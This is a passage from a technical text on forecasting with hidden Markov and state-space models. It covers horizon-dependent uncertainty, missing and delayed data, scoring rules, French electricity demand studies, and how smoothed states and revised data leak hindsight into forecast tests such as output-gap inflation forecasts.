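The noise w_t and the measurement error still each have variance 1. Each predict step multiplies the mean by c and turns a variance v into c²v + 1. The effect of repeating this step depends on whether c is below, equal to or above 1. The table gives the variance of the state prediction, starting from each model's steady filtered variance.

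| Steps ahead | c = 0.8 (stationary) | c = 1 (random walk) | c = 1.2 (unstable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.62 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 2.54 | 5.62 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 10.62 | 110 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 20.62 | 4,310 |

With c = 0.8, each step shrinks the existing uncertainty before adding new noise. The forecast variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, the long-run variance of the state, and the forecast mean returns to 0. The course notes *25 Spring 439/639 TSA* (2025) give the same result for a wide class of stationary series. For a moving average of recent random shocks, the forecast variance fully reaches its limit once the horizon is longer than the span of the average, and past data then contribute nothing to the forecast.

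In the random walk, the variance grows by 1 at every step and the mean stays the same. The lecture notes *Nonstationary Time Series Models* explain this by writing the future level as the present level plus all the shocks in between. The shocks don't decay, so today's level remains the best central forecast at every horizon, but the range around it widens with each step.

With c = 1.2, an error in the estimate of the current state grows by 20% at each step, so an error of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps. Forecasts further ahead are therefore more sensitive to the current state and also less accurate.

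Without a long-run average to compare with, a forecaster has to choose the largest acceptable error instead. If the standard deviation of the error may not exceed 3, forecasts can extend eight steps ahead in the random walk and three in the unstable model. In the stationary model, the error never reaches that limit. Better measurements again help only a little, since even knowing the present state exactly would add only one step in the random walk and one in the unstable model.

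### Gaps in the record

A filter can treat a missing observation exactly like a future one, by skipping the correction and applying only the transition rule. Zucchini and MacDonald derive this rule from the correction formula. When an observation is known only roughly, for example as a count above 10, the forecaster multiplies each state's probability by the chance of a count above 10 in that state. A missing observation could have had any value, so the chance is 1 in every state and the correction changes nothing.

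Skipping the correction works only if the gap itself is not evidence about the state. Suppose the director stays at home on 40 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones, and does not appear on day 4. A guard who skips the correction keeps the predicted probability of rain, 0.376. But the director is four times as likely to be absent in rain, and accounting for this raises the probability to 0.707. Speekenbrink and Visser (2021), in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models*, simulated data whose gaps depended on the hidden state and found that modelling this dependence reduced bias. Future observations never require such a model, because they are missing today whatever the weather will be.

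In an unstable model, missing readings can make a filter's average error variance grow without bound. Suppose each reading arrives over a wireless network with probability p, independently of the others. With c = 1.2, a gap of k steps multiplies the existing variance by 1.44^k, and the chance of losing k readings in a row is (1 − p)^k. The average variance stays bounded only if 1.44 × (1 − p) is below 1, so p must be above 0.306. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) proves that the same threshold, 1 − 1/λ², holds for many systems with several dimensions, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that moves the state. The threshold can be higher if several parts of the state grow equally fast and a single reading isn't enough to distinguish them.

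Below the threshold, the filter may still work most of the time. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, show that for any arrival probability above zero, the variance settles into a steady long-run mix of low and high values, under standard conditions that this example meets. With p = 0.2, the long-run average variance is infinite because long gaps between observations, though rare, raise the variance so much. This may be acceptable if the error only needs to be small on most days, but not if a single large error would break the system.

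### Reporting delays and nowcasts

The horizon runs from the last observation used to the time of the target, not from when the forecaster issues the forecast. If observations arrive d steps late, every forecast's horizon is d steps longer.

Suppose the guard learns about the umbrella from a logbook that arrives two days late. On the morning of day 5, the latest entry is for day 3. The probability of rain *today* is a two-step prediction, 0.451, and the probability for tomorrow is a three-step prediction, 0.480. For the random walk, a two-step delay raises the variance of the present state from 0.62 to 2.62.

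An estimate of the present made from incomplete data is called a *nowcast*. If no data for the present period has arrived, the nowcast is a prediction, even though its target is not in the future. Chauvet was in this position in October 2012, when the newest recession probability was for August. If some series arrive sooner than others, the forecaster can correct the prediction with those and add the rest later. Until the rest arrive, the nowcast is a filtered estimate based on part of the data.

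Economists have tried to measure how far ahead forecasts remain useful under these conditions. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* defines the *content* of a forecast as the proportion by which it reduces the mean squared error, compared with always forecasting the long-run average. The content horizon is the point beyond which the content is zero. For the guard who knows today's weather, the content is the 16, 2.6 and 0.4 per cent computed above. Meteorologists rarely publish forecasts beyond their content horizon, according to *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast*, a Bank of Canada study, but economists had little agreement about where theirs was.

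Breitung and Knüppel (2021) developed statistical tests for this limit in *How far can we forecast*. The Bundesbank's earlier summary of their work, *The trouble with predictions* (2018), reports results for the average forecasts of professional economists in the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly from 1995 to 2016. The shortest horizon was often the current quarter, whose value was still unknown. On average, forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were informative for about two quarters ahead, and forecasts of consumer price inflation for about three.

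Inflation looks more predictable here only because the forecasters measured it over a whole year, which makes it roughly the sum of four quarterly rates. Two quarters ahead, one of those four rates is already known, and a forecaster can beat the long-run average just by including it. Three quarters ahead, all four are unknown, but information about the current quarter still helps. The Bundesbank summary therefore suggests that forecasters knew something about the current quarter's inflation but nothing useful about the next quarter's.

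The tests assume that the long-run average stays constant, and with about twenty years of data they could easily miss a small amount of predictive content. Eurosystem staff still publish projections up to three years ahead. Breitung and Knüppel recommend reading the projections for the later years as scenarios, because they depend on assumed interest rates.

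## From state estimates to forecasts of observations

Most people who ask for a forecast want to know about something they can measure, such as umbrellas, earthquakes or electricity demand. To forecast it with a hidden Markov model, we first predict the hidden state, then use the observation rule to turn that prediction into a forecast of what will be observed.

### A weighted average over states

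If the guard knew that day 4 would be rainy, the chance of an umbrella would be 0.9. If the guard knew that it would be dry, the chance would be 0.2. The guard knows only that rain has probability 0.376, so the forecast is the average of the two, weighted by the state prediction:

0.376 × 0.9 + 0.624 × 0.2 = 0.463.

For any horizon h, the same step is

p(y_t+h | y_1:t) = Σ p(y_t+h | x_t+h) p(x_t+h | y_1:t), summing over x_t+h.

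The old observations drop out of the first factor because each observation depends only on the state at its own time. The result is a *mixture* of the states' observation distributions, each weighted by the predicted probability of its state. In the earthquake forecasts, Zucchini and MacDonald mix the same three distributions of yearly counts at every horizon, and only the weights change.

Some users of hidden Markov models care mainly about this mixture. Selvaratnam, Bastide and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables*, study a bank's losses from events such as system failures and faulty transactions. They are more interested in the high quantiles of future losses (levels that losses will rarely exceed) than in the bank's current regime. Their one-step forecast sums over the present and next states, and it uses the past only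 through the filtered distribution.

### What a plug-in forecast leaves out

A *plug-in forecast* treats the best guess of the state as certain. On day 3 the guard thinks dry weather has probability 0.809. If the guard rounds this up to 1, rain on day 4 has probability 0.3 and an umbrella has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, instead of 0.463 without rounding. The error is larger if the guard treats the best guess for day 4, which is also dry weather, as certain. The forecast probability of an umbrella is then 0.2.

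Bechhoefer recommends averaging over all the states for this reason, and points out that when the most likely state is the wrong one, the filter's probabilities are often close to even. Using only the most likely state can also cause a large error when the probabilities are far from even. Suppose that a bank's losses pass some threshold with probability 0.001 in a calm month and 0.2 in a bad one, and that next month has a 90 per cent chance of being calm. The correct probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021. Assuming that the month will be calm gives 0.001, which is about 21 times too small.

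For quantities that vary continuously, the usual symptom is an interval that is too narrow. The law of total variance splits the forecast variance into two parts:

forecast variance = average observation noise + variance of the expected observation across states.

The second part arises because the forecaster doesn't know the future state. In the noisy random walk, the first part is 1 and the second is 0.618 plus 1 for each step ahead. The table shows what happens to a stated 90 per cent interval when the forecaster leaves out some of this uncertainty.

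| Treated as certain | Variance, 1 step | Actual coverage | Variance, 5 steps | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 | 90% | 6.62 | 90% |
| Today's state | 2.00 | 85% | 6.00 | 88% |
| The future state | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 | 48% |

All three forecasts have the same centre, so their average errors would be the same. At longer horizons, ignoring uncertainty about the future state matters more and ignoring uncertainty about today's state matters less, because the uncertainty from the state's later movement far exceeds the uncertainty about where it is today.

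The same two parts appear in a model of French electricity demand by de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*. Their hidden state is a set of multipliers on the effects of the weather and the calendar, and the multipliers drift over time. The forecast variance is

σ² + fᵀPf,

where σ² is the noise, P is the covariance matrix of the estimated multipliers and f lists the sizes of the effects at the time being forecast. An uncertain multiplier on temperature therefore adds little variance on a mild day and a lot on a day when temperature has a large effect.

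### One number instead of a distribution

People often want a single number as a forecast, and the best number depends on how they will measure the error. Suppose a factory draws about 10 megawatts (MW) when one production line is running and about 20 MW when both are, with a standard deviation of 2 MW in each case. The electricity supplier cannot see the lines, but estimates a probability of 0.6 that only one will run tomorrow and 0.4 that both will. The forecast distribution has two peaks, and its mean, median and mode are far apart.

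| Number reported | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of being within 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 14.0 MW | 28.0 | 4.82 | 4% |
| Median, 11.9 MW | 32.3 | 4.60 | 15% |
| Mode, 10.0 MW | 44.0 | 4.96 | 23% |

The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. The last column is the complement of *zero-one loss*, which counts every miss beyond a set margin as equally bad. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best forecast under this loss is the value with the most probability within that margin, which is roughly the mode. The mean here is 14 MW, though demand will almost never be near it. Someone buying power for many such factories would still want the mean, because the errors partly cancel, but someone setting up a machine that works only within 1 MW of the planned load would want the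 mode.

Gneiting shows that changing the error measure can change which forecaster scores best. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a statistician who knows how the data arise always reports the true mean, a pessimist reports 0.05 every day, and an optimist reports 5. The statistician wins on squared error, but the pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician could have won on the other measures too by reporting a different feature of the same distribution for each. Gneiting therefore recommends that whoever requests a forecast either name the loss in advance or ask for a specific feature, such as the mean.

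The mode is harder to elicit than the mean or the median. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) notes that many loss functions make the mean or the median the best report, but for counts, essentially only zero-one loss does this for the mode. The paper also mentions that the Bank of England's inflation report gave all three. The three can move further apart as the forecast horizon grows, even when the distribution has only one peak. In the earthquake forecast for 2036, the mode is 14, the median 16.2 and the mean 18.0.

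### A whole future path

Answering a question about several days together takes more than a correct distribution for each day. The guard's chance of seeing an umbrella is 0.463 on day 4 and 0.515 on day 5. Multiplying the chances of no umbrella, as if the days were independent, gives a 0.740 chance of at least one umbrella. The guard's earlier calculation gave 0.694, which is lower because dry days tend to come together. The two daily figures alone are consistent with any answer from 0.515 to 0.979.

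Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove this in general for continuous quantities in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. Infinitely many joint distributions are consistent with any set of separate distributions for each horizon. These joint distributions can give different probabilities for events that depend on the path, such as a machine's vibration first passing a safety limit at a particular time, or a week's deliveries exceeding a warehouse's capacity.

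The expected total of several future readings is the sum of their expected values, whether or not the readings are dependent, but the variance of the total depends on how they are correlated. In the random walk, the next five readings have forecast variances of 2.62, 3.62, 4.62, 5.62 and 6.62. These add up to 23.1, but the correct variance of the total is 75.5, because tomorrow's movement and the error in today's state estimate both affect all five readings. A nominal 90 per cent interval for the total that assumed independence would contain the outcome about 64 per cent of the time.

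A hidden Markov model supplies the missing dependence. For two steps, the joint forecast is

p(y_t+1, y_t+2 | y_1:t) = Σ p(x_t+1 | y_1:t) p(y_t+1 | x_t+1) p(x_t+2 | x_t+1) p(y_t+2 | x_t+2),

summing over both future states. For longer paths it is usually easier for a program to run the hidden model forward several thousand times from states drawn from the filtered distribution, with a random observation at each step. The share of paths in which the event happens estimates its probability. The program must follow one state through the whole path. If it drew a new state for each day from that day's state prediction, every day would look right and the paths would be wrong.

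This is an advantage over many recent forecasting systems. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many different series, and found that two thirds of them produce only single numbers or a separate distribution for each step. The first version of Chronos, one of these models, generated paths, but its successors switched to separate quantiles for each step, which their developers found more accurate and much faster.

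Users of such systems have to add the dependence themselves. *PathFM* (2026) tests several ways of doing so without changing the predicted quantiles. The best was a simple method that used each series' recent history to estimate how strongly neighbouring values are related, then linked the simulated values accordingly. The paper's own method, which generates whole paths directly, did better than assuming independence, but the test was inconclusive about whether it beat this simple method. Separate forecasts can therefore be combined into good paths if the user has a reasonable estimate of the dependence.

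### Scoring forecasts one at a time

On day 4 the director will either have an umbrella or not, and neither outcome can show whether 0.463 was the right probability. Judging probability forecasts takes many outcomes and a rule for scoring the forecasts against them.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With a forecast of 0.463 for an umbrella, the guard scores ln 0.463 = −0.77 if there is one and ln 0.537 = −0.62 if there isn't. For continuous quantities, the density replaces the probability. Higher scores are better, although some papers, such as *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025), reverse the sign.

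If the true chance is 0.463, a guard who reports it will average −0.690. Reporting 0.41 averages −0.696, reporting 0.2 averages −0.866, and every other number also does worse than the truth. A score with this property is *strictly proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review a family of such scores in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The true distribution has the best expected score under all of them, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cautions that they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The log score penalizes overconfidence especially heavily. If even one event occurs that the forecaster gave probability zero, the average falls to minus infinity, however good the other forecasts were.

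Since the filter's divisor Z is the forecast probability of what then happened, the log-likelihood is also the total log score.

A score combines several qualities into one number, so forecasters also check *calibration* separately. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For intervals, the corresponding check is *coverage*, meaning that 90 per cent intervals should contain about 90 per cent of the outcomes. Intervals for counts can seldom have exactly the intended probability, because their endpoints are whole numbers. For example, Zucchini and MacDonald's 90 per cent intervals for earthquake counts contain between 90.7 and 93.2 per cent of the probability under their model.

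Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the long run the director carries an umbrella on 55 per cent of days, so a guard who forecasts 0.55 every morning is perfectly calibrated without using any past observations of umbrellas. A good forecast is also *sharp*, meaning that its intervals are narrow or its probabilities are far from the long-run average. Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel, such as intervals too wide in summer and too narrow in winter.

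All these checks can run on successive one-step forecasts. At each time step, the forecaster uses the data so far to forecast the next observation, then sees it and records the score. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, based an approach to statistics on this procedure and called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". The *prequential principle* is that one should judge a forecasting method only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) explains that, under this principle, outcomes that might have happened but didn't are irrelevant.

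The abstract of Dawid's tutorial *Prequential Analysis* compares this with cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out some of the data and predicts it from the rest. Neither method uses an observation in its own forecast. But cross-validation can use Tuesday's value to forecast Monday's, as well as the reverse. A prequential test forecasts each value only from earlier ones, as someone forecasting online must.

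The totals also help choose between models. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) argues that picking the model with the best cumulative prequential score should typically select the right one as data accumulate. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the prequential principle itself "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle.

Under the prequential principle, two hidden Markov models that make the same forecasts get the same score, even if they disagree completely about the hidden states. Good estimates of past or present states therefore improve the score only if they improve the forecasts.

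### Forecasting French electricity demand

Launay and colleagues tested their method, which omits smoothing, on five years of half-hourly demand from the customers of Électricité de France (EDF), from April 2006 to March 2011. They built 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day, so the model for noon uses only demand at noon on earlier days.

In each model, demand is the hidden state plus noise. The state combines three effects:

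- a base level that follows a random walk, multiplied by a factor for the type of day, of which there are nine;
- a heating effect, proportional to how far the temperature is below a threshold, with a strength that also follows a random walk;
- a cooling effect of constant strength, since cooling matters less in France.

The typical step sizes of the two random walks also change over time, so the base level can move faster when habits change suddenly. For example, its estimated step size roughly doubled during the August holidays.

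The first year of data was used to find a reasonable starting distribution. After that, a particle filter with 100,000 particles was run for each model. Updating the filter and forecasting one day ahead took about a second per model on a single processor core, and forecasting up to five days ahead took about three seconds. When an observation was so unexpected that nearly all the weight would have gone to less than 0.1 per cent of the particles, the filter treated it as missing. This happened for 307 of about 70,000 half-hours, mostly on or around holidays.

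The comparison was with the forecasts EDF had used, which were available from January 2009. Accuracy was measured by the average absolute error as a percentage of demand.

| One day ahead | Particle filter | EDF's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1.43% | 1.23% |
| Without bank holidays | 1.17% | 1.22% |

"Bank holidays" here also includes the days next to them and the summer and winter breaks, which together make up about a quarter of the four years that the filter ran. So the filter did slightly better on ordinary days and clearly worse on the days that are hardest to forecast, for which EDF had a more detailed calendar.

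The filter and EDF did not have the same information. The filter used the temperatures that later occurred, while EDF had to rely on weather forecasts. The filter also used consolidated demand figures, which become available only three weeks later, so in live use it would have had only rough estimates. EDF had experts who adjusted the forecasts by hand, and one of the two forecasts it averaged took in new data about every four hours. Because each side had advantages, a difference of 0.05 percentage points can't show which method would do better in practice. The study also did not run a version with smoothing, so its support for leaving smoothing out is that the filter alone came close to a working utility's accuracy.

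The choice of error measure is less of a concern. The filter's point forecast was the mean, which does not minimise percentage error, but when errors are this small, the forecast that does is only a few hundredths of a per cent lower.

The intervals show how uncertainty about the state grows with the horizon. The table gives the average width of the 90 per cent intervals and the share of observed demands that fell inside the demand intervals.

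| Days ahead | Width for the state (MW) | Width for demand (MW) | Coverage for demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,746 | 3,036 | 92.5% |
| 2 | 3,721 | 3,948 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 4,506 | 4,697 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 5,192 | 5,359 | 94.5% |
| 5 | 5,815 | 5,965 | 94.9% |

If the distributions are roughly Gaussian, these widths imply observation noise with a standard deviation of about 400 MW at every horizon. Uncertainty about the state accounts for about 82 per cent of the forecast variance one day ahead and 95 per cent five days ahead. A plug-in forecast that treated the predicted state as certain would have had intervals about 1,300 MW wide instead of 3,036 MW.

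Coverage was above 90 per cent throughout and rose with the horizon, so the intervals were somewhat too wide. For an electricity company, this is safer than intervals that are too narrow, though it means paying for more reserve capacity than necessary. Because the 48 models are independent, the study's forecasts can't give the probability that demand will exceed some limit at some point during the day. That would require a model of how errors at different half-hours are related.

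### Two studies from 2026

In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) also fit 48 half-hourly models, this time to demand across the whole of France. They forecast two days ahead and test from January 2024 to June 2026. Their inputs are numerical summaries of how demand and temperature moved over windows of 2 to 168 days. A Kalman filter tracks how much weight each group of summaries should get, and the final forecast combines the results for the different windows.

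The study measures how much filtering contributes by comparing models with and without it. The root-mean-square error was 1,168 MW with the filter and 1,260 MW without it. Adding a Kalman filter to a more traditional model with hand-chosen inputs reduced the error from 1,504 to 1,280 MW. TiDE, a neural network, had an error of 1,205 MW, which was not significantly worse than the best result. Chronos-2, which was not trained on this series and had less calendar information, had an error of 1,774 MW.

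The best method's average percentage error was 1.66 per cent. That is higher than in the 2012 study, but the horizon was twice as long and the customers and years differed. Like Launay and colleagues, Drobac and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

de Vilmarest and colleagues used real weather forecasts, from three different products, and their results indicate how much this matters. They forecast national demand 24 hours ahead with the same model each time and changed only the weather forecast. In 2023 the typical error was 1,112 MW with the best of the three and 1,251 MW with the worst, a difference of 12 per cent. The filter's advantage over EDF on ordinary days in the 2012 study was about 4 per cent, so knowing the actual temperatures could easily account for all of it. Averaging the demand forecasts from the three weather products with equal weights brought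 the error down to 1,097 MW.

Their filter's own forecast distributions were already well calibrated, but they were computed as if the noise were equally large every day. Letting the size of the noise vary with the season, temperature and holidays lowered the *continuous ranked probability score*, an average error over all the quantiles of the forecast, only from 285 to 281 MW. The extreme quantiles improved more, with the error falling by 14 per cent at the 1 per cent quantile and by 11 per cent at the 99 per cent quantile.

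The best version also accounted for how far apart the demand forecasts from the three weather products were. Compared with the plain filter and a single weather product, it reduced the errors of the two extreme quantiles by 21 and 17 per cent. When the weather forecasts disagree, tomorrow's temperature is harder to predict than usual, and the plain filter's variance formula has no term for this added uncertainty.

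## Forecast tests that use hindsight

Two of the three electricity studies gave their models temperatures that nobody knew when the forecasts were due. A test on old data can also use hindsight through the state estimate, and this is easier to miss. If an analyst forecasts each day's observation from the previous day's state, smoothed over the full record, that state already reflects the observation being forecast.

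### How a smoothed state leaks the outcome

Suppose someone checks the guard's method after day 3. The forecast from the filtered state of day 2 gave no umbrella on day 3 a probability of 0.343. Starting from the smoothed state of day 2 lowers the predicted probability of rain on day 3 from 0.653 to 0.620. The probability of no umbrella is then 0.620 × 0.1 + 0.380 × 0.8 = 0.366. The director had no umbrella that day, so the log score rises from −1.07 to −1.00. This improvement is false, because the smoothed estimate differs from the filtered one only in that it already uses the day 3 observation.

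The score would have risen with the other outcome too.

| Outcome on day 3 | Probability from the filtered state | Probability from the smoothed state |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.343 | 0.366 |
| Umbrella | 0.657 | 0.670 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.036 |

The probabilities in the last column add up to more than one, so they cannot come from a single forecast. The test uses a different forecast for each outcome, selected after the outcome is known.

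A short calculation shows that this kind of leak never lowers the score. Let b be the probability of the actual outcome given the present state, here 0.31 if day 2 was rainy and 0.59 if it was dry. The honest forecast is the average of b under the filtered distribution. Smoothing multiplies each filtered probability by b and rescales, so the leaked forecast is the average of b² divided by the average of b:

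leaked probability = honest probability + (variance of b) / (honest probability).

For the guard, the variance of b is 0.0081, and dividing it by 0.343 gives the extra 0.024. The leak disappears only if the outcome is equally likely in every present state, in which case knowing the state would not help the forecast.

Averaged over both outcomes, the forecast made without hindsight scores −0.643 and the one made with hindsight scores −0.608. Over 100 such forecasts, the difference adds up to 3.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 33. An analyst who tested one model with smoothed states and another with filtered states could easily choose the worse model.

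The effect is larger in the noisy random walk. A one-step forecast that uses only the observations available at the time has an average squared error of 2.62. Starting from the fully smoothed state reduces this to 1.55. Even a forecaster who knew the present state exactly would have an average squared error of 2, so no real forecaster could reach the accuracy measured by this test.

This happens because the smoother has already used the reading, so the remaining error in the smoothed state is uncorrelated with it. The apparent squared error is therefore the squared error with perfect knowledge of the state minus the smoothed variance (2 − 0.447 one step ahead), whereas the true squared error adds the filtered variance instead (2 + 0.618). The difference is 1.07 at every horizon, which is 41 per cent of the true squared error one step ahead, 16 per cent five steps ahead and 9 per cent ten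 steps ahead.

Sometimes the state estimate uses data from after the forecast's stated date but before the target date. A forecast for day 5, dated day 2, might start from an estimate that uses data from day 3. The forecast horizon is then two days instead of the stated three, although the outcome itself does not leak into the estimate.

### Other routes for hindsight

Smoothing is one of four common routes by which later information gets into a test:

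- smoothed states, which use observations from after the forecast date;
- parameters fitted on the full sample, along with choices such as which model to use and how many past values to include;
- revised data, such as corrected GDP figures;
- inputs that became known only later, such as the temperatures in the electricity studies.

A single test can use all four, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Research on the *output gap* is a rare case where they can be separated.

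### Predicting inflation from the output gap

The output gap is the difference between an economy's actual output and its trend. Nobody can observe the trend, so economists estimate it, often as a hidden state. Many expect inflation to rise when output is above trend, and if they are right, the gap should help predict inflation.

In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) tested US inflation forecasts based on 12 ways of estimating the output gap. They forecast consumer price inflation over a year, for the period 1969 to 1998, and compared the results with those of an autoregression, which predicts inflation only from its own past.

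The first run of the comparison used output gaps computed from the figures published in early 2000 and fitted the forecasting equation to the whole period. The second run went through the record quarter by quarter, using the output figures available at the time and re-estimating everything as new figures arrived.

With hindsight, all 12 gap measures beat the autoregression. Their typical errors were 0.77 to 0.94 times the autoregression's, and ten of the improvements were significant at the 5 per cent level. In real time, six measures did worse than the autoregression, and none of the other six was significantly better. The table gives the ratios for five of the measures, named after the economists who proposed them, and for a predictor that requires no estimate of the trend.

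| Predictor | Error relative to the autoregression, with hindsight | Error relative to the autoregression, in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Gerlach–Smets gap | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Kuttner gap | 0.810 | 0.977 |
| Hodrick–Prescott gap | 0.869 | 1.011 |
| Harvey–Clark gap | 0.904 | 1.123 |
| Harvey–Jaeger gap | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Growth of nominal output | 0.811 | 0.843 |

A forecaster who relied on the hindsight test would also have chosen the wrong measure. The Harvey–Jaeger gap ranked last of the 12 with hindsight but first in real time. Later data also changed it the least. Its real-time and final values had opposite signs in only 7 per cent of quarters, compared with 53 per cent for the Kuttner gap. However, the Harvey–Jaeger gap's real-time advantage was not statistically significant, and it did worse than the autoregression in the second half of the period.

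The two gaps that looked best with hindsight, Gerlach–Smets and Kuttner, come from models that treat inflation as one of the observations. Their final estimates for 1975, for example, therefore use inflation in 1976, which is the inflation they were then used to predict. This is the same kind of leak as in the umbrella example, although part of the advantage could also have come from fitting the models' parameters to the same inflation figures.

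In early 1969, for example, an economist computing the Hodrick–Prescott gap would have found output below trend for the previous two years. The final version of the gap puts output above trend in the second of those years. A forecaster in 1969 would have expected inflation to ease, while the same equation with the final gap would have predicted rising inflation.

The comparison between the two runs mixes at least three of the four routes, but the autoregression gives an idea of how much one of them matters. It uses no output gap, and the study used a single version of the price data throughout, so neither smoothing nor data revision can affect it. Its typical error still rose by about a fifth, from 1.91 percentage points in the first run to 2.31 in the second, because the second run estimated the equation on past data only.

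The results for nominal growth suggest that the output figures did contain useful information. In real time, using nominal growth as a predictor reduced the error by 16 per cent, a significant improvement, though all of it came from the years before 1984. None of the 12 gaps did as well. Orphanides and van Norden reported these results in a preliminary draft and noted that the results changed somewhat with the starting year of the data.

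### How much of the revision is smoothing

A companion paper on the gap estimates themselves separates the routes. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, studied US estimates from 1966 to 1997. Four of their eight methods are models with a hidden trend and a hidden cycle. For these they computed the gap in four ways, each with one more kind of hindsight than the last:

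1. filtered, with the data and parameters available at the time;
2. filtered, with revised data, but still only up to the quarter in question;
3. filtered, with revised data and with parameters fitted on the whole record;
4. smoothed, with the same data and parameters.

Smoothing alone causes the difference between the last two. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of each change as a percentage of output.

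| Model | Revised data | Full-sample parameters | Smoothing | Total revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 2.78 |
| Kuttner | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 | 3.97 |
| Harvey–Clark | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Gerlach–Smets | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.02 | 2.17 |

The parts do not add up to the total, because they sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel one another.

Smoothing is the largest source of revision only in the Harvey–Clark model, where it typically moves the estimate by 1.44 per cent of output, compared with a standard deviation of 2.17 for the final gap. In the Kuttner model it is the smallest source. The Watson and Kuttner models assume that trend growth never changes, but US growth slowed during the period, so each new year of data lowered the estimated trend and raised the estimates of past gaps. A filter with the wrong growth rate will misestimate the current gap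 even if it uses no later observations.

Other work also finds that the mix of causes varies. *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap* uses estimates published from 1999 to 2006. It attributes most of the uncertainty to unstable parameters and finds that data revisions play only a minor role in the euro area but a larger one in the United States.

The same leak can occur without an explicit hidden Markov model. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, which many economists use to remove a trend, draws a smooth curve through the whole series, so each point on the curve depends on later data. Porcellotti (2024), in *Real-time Reliable Output Gap Estimates based on a Forecast Augmented Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, describes the one-sided alternative, which reruns the filter every quarter and keeps only the newest value. These values use no later data, but they are revised a lot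 afterward because the curve is poorly determined at its end. To reduce these revisions, Porcellotti appends professional forecasts for the current quarter and the next four before running the filter. The resulting output gap estimates needed smaller revisions and predicted inflation, unemployment and growth better.

This remedy involves no hindsight, because the professional forecasts existed at the time. It works only because those forecasts add new information. Appending the filter's own forecasts, which extend the trend in a straight line, would leave the estimate unchanged.

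### Large revisions and stated uncertainty

A real-time estimate can still be useful after a large revision. Mitchell (2005), in *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates*, argues that a point estimate is only the centre of a range, so some revision should be expected. Users can still draw sound conclusions from the estimate if the forecaster reports the range and final values fall within it as often as they should.

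A model implies how large its smoothing revisions should be, as in the random walk. Orphanides and van Norden checked their four models against this. In the Watson and Kuttner models, the revisions due to smoothing stayed within their 95 per cent bands in virtually every quarter, but the total revisions often fell outside theirs, even after the bands were widened to allow for uncertain parameters. The typical total revision in the Kuttner model was 3.98 per cent of output, three times the average standard error of 1.32. In the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the total revisions were no larger than the stated uncertainty implied, but the Gerlach–Smets uncertainty was so large that the output gap was almost never distinguishable from zero.

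So Mitchell's defence works for smoothing, but parameters and data can change in ways that the stated range does not cover. Mitchell's own experiments for the euro area found that the measures of uncertainty could be as unreliable as the estimates. The suggested remedy is to combine the distributions from several models, and *Measuring Output Gap Uncertainty* (Garratt, Mitchell and Vahey, 2010) does this with a large number of models of inflation and the output gap. It reports that the combined forecasts of US inflation were well calibrated in real time, unlike those from simple models of inflation alone. The gap may therefore help to describe the uncertainty about inflation even where it does little to improve the central forecast.

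A hindsight test is still invalid. The case for real-time estimates depends on how well they and their stated ranges perform in real time, and a test that starts from final estimates doesn't measure that.

### Weather forecasts that start from a reanalysis

In weather forecasting, the later data cover hours instead of years. A global weather model starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines recent observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle. A *reanalysis* is a set of such estimates that a weather centre computes for past dates. Many machine-learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many published tests also start their forecasts from it.

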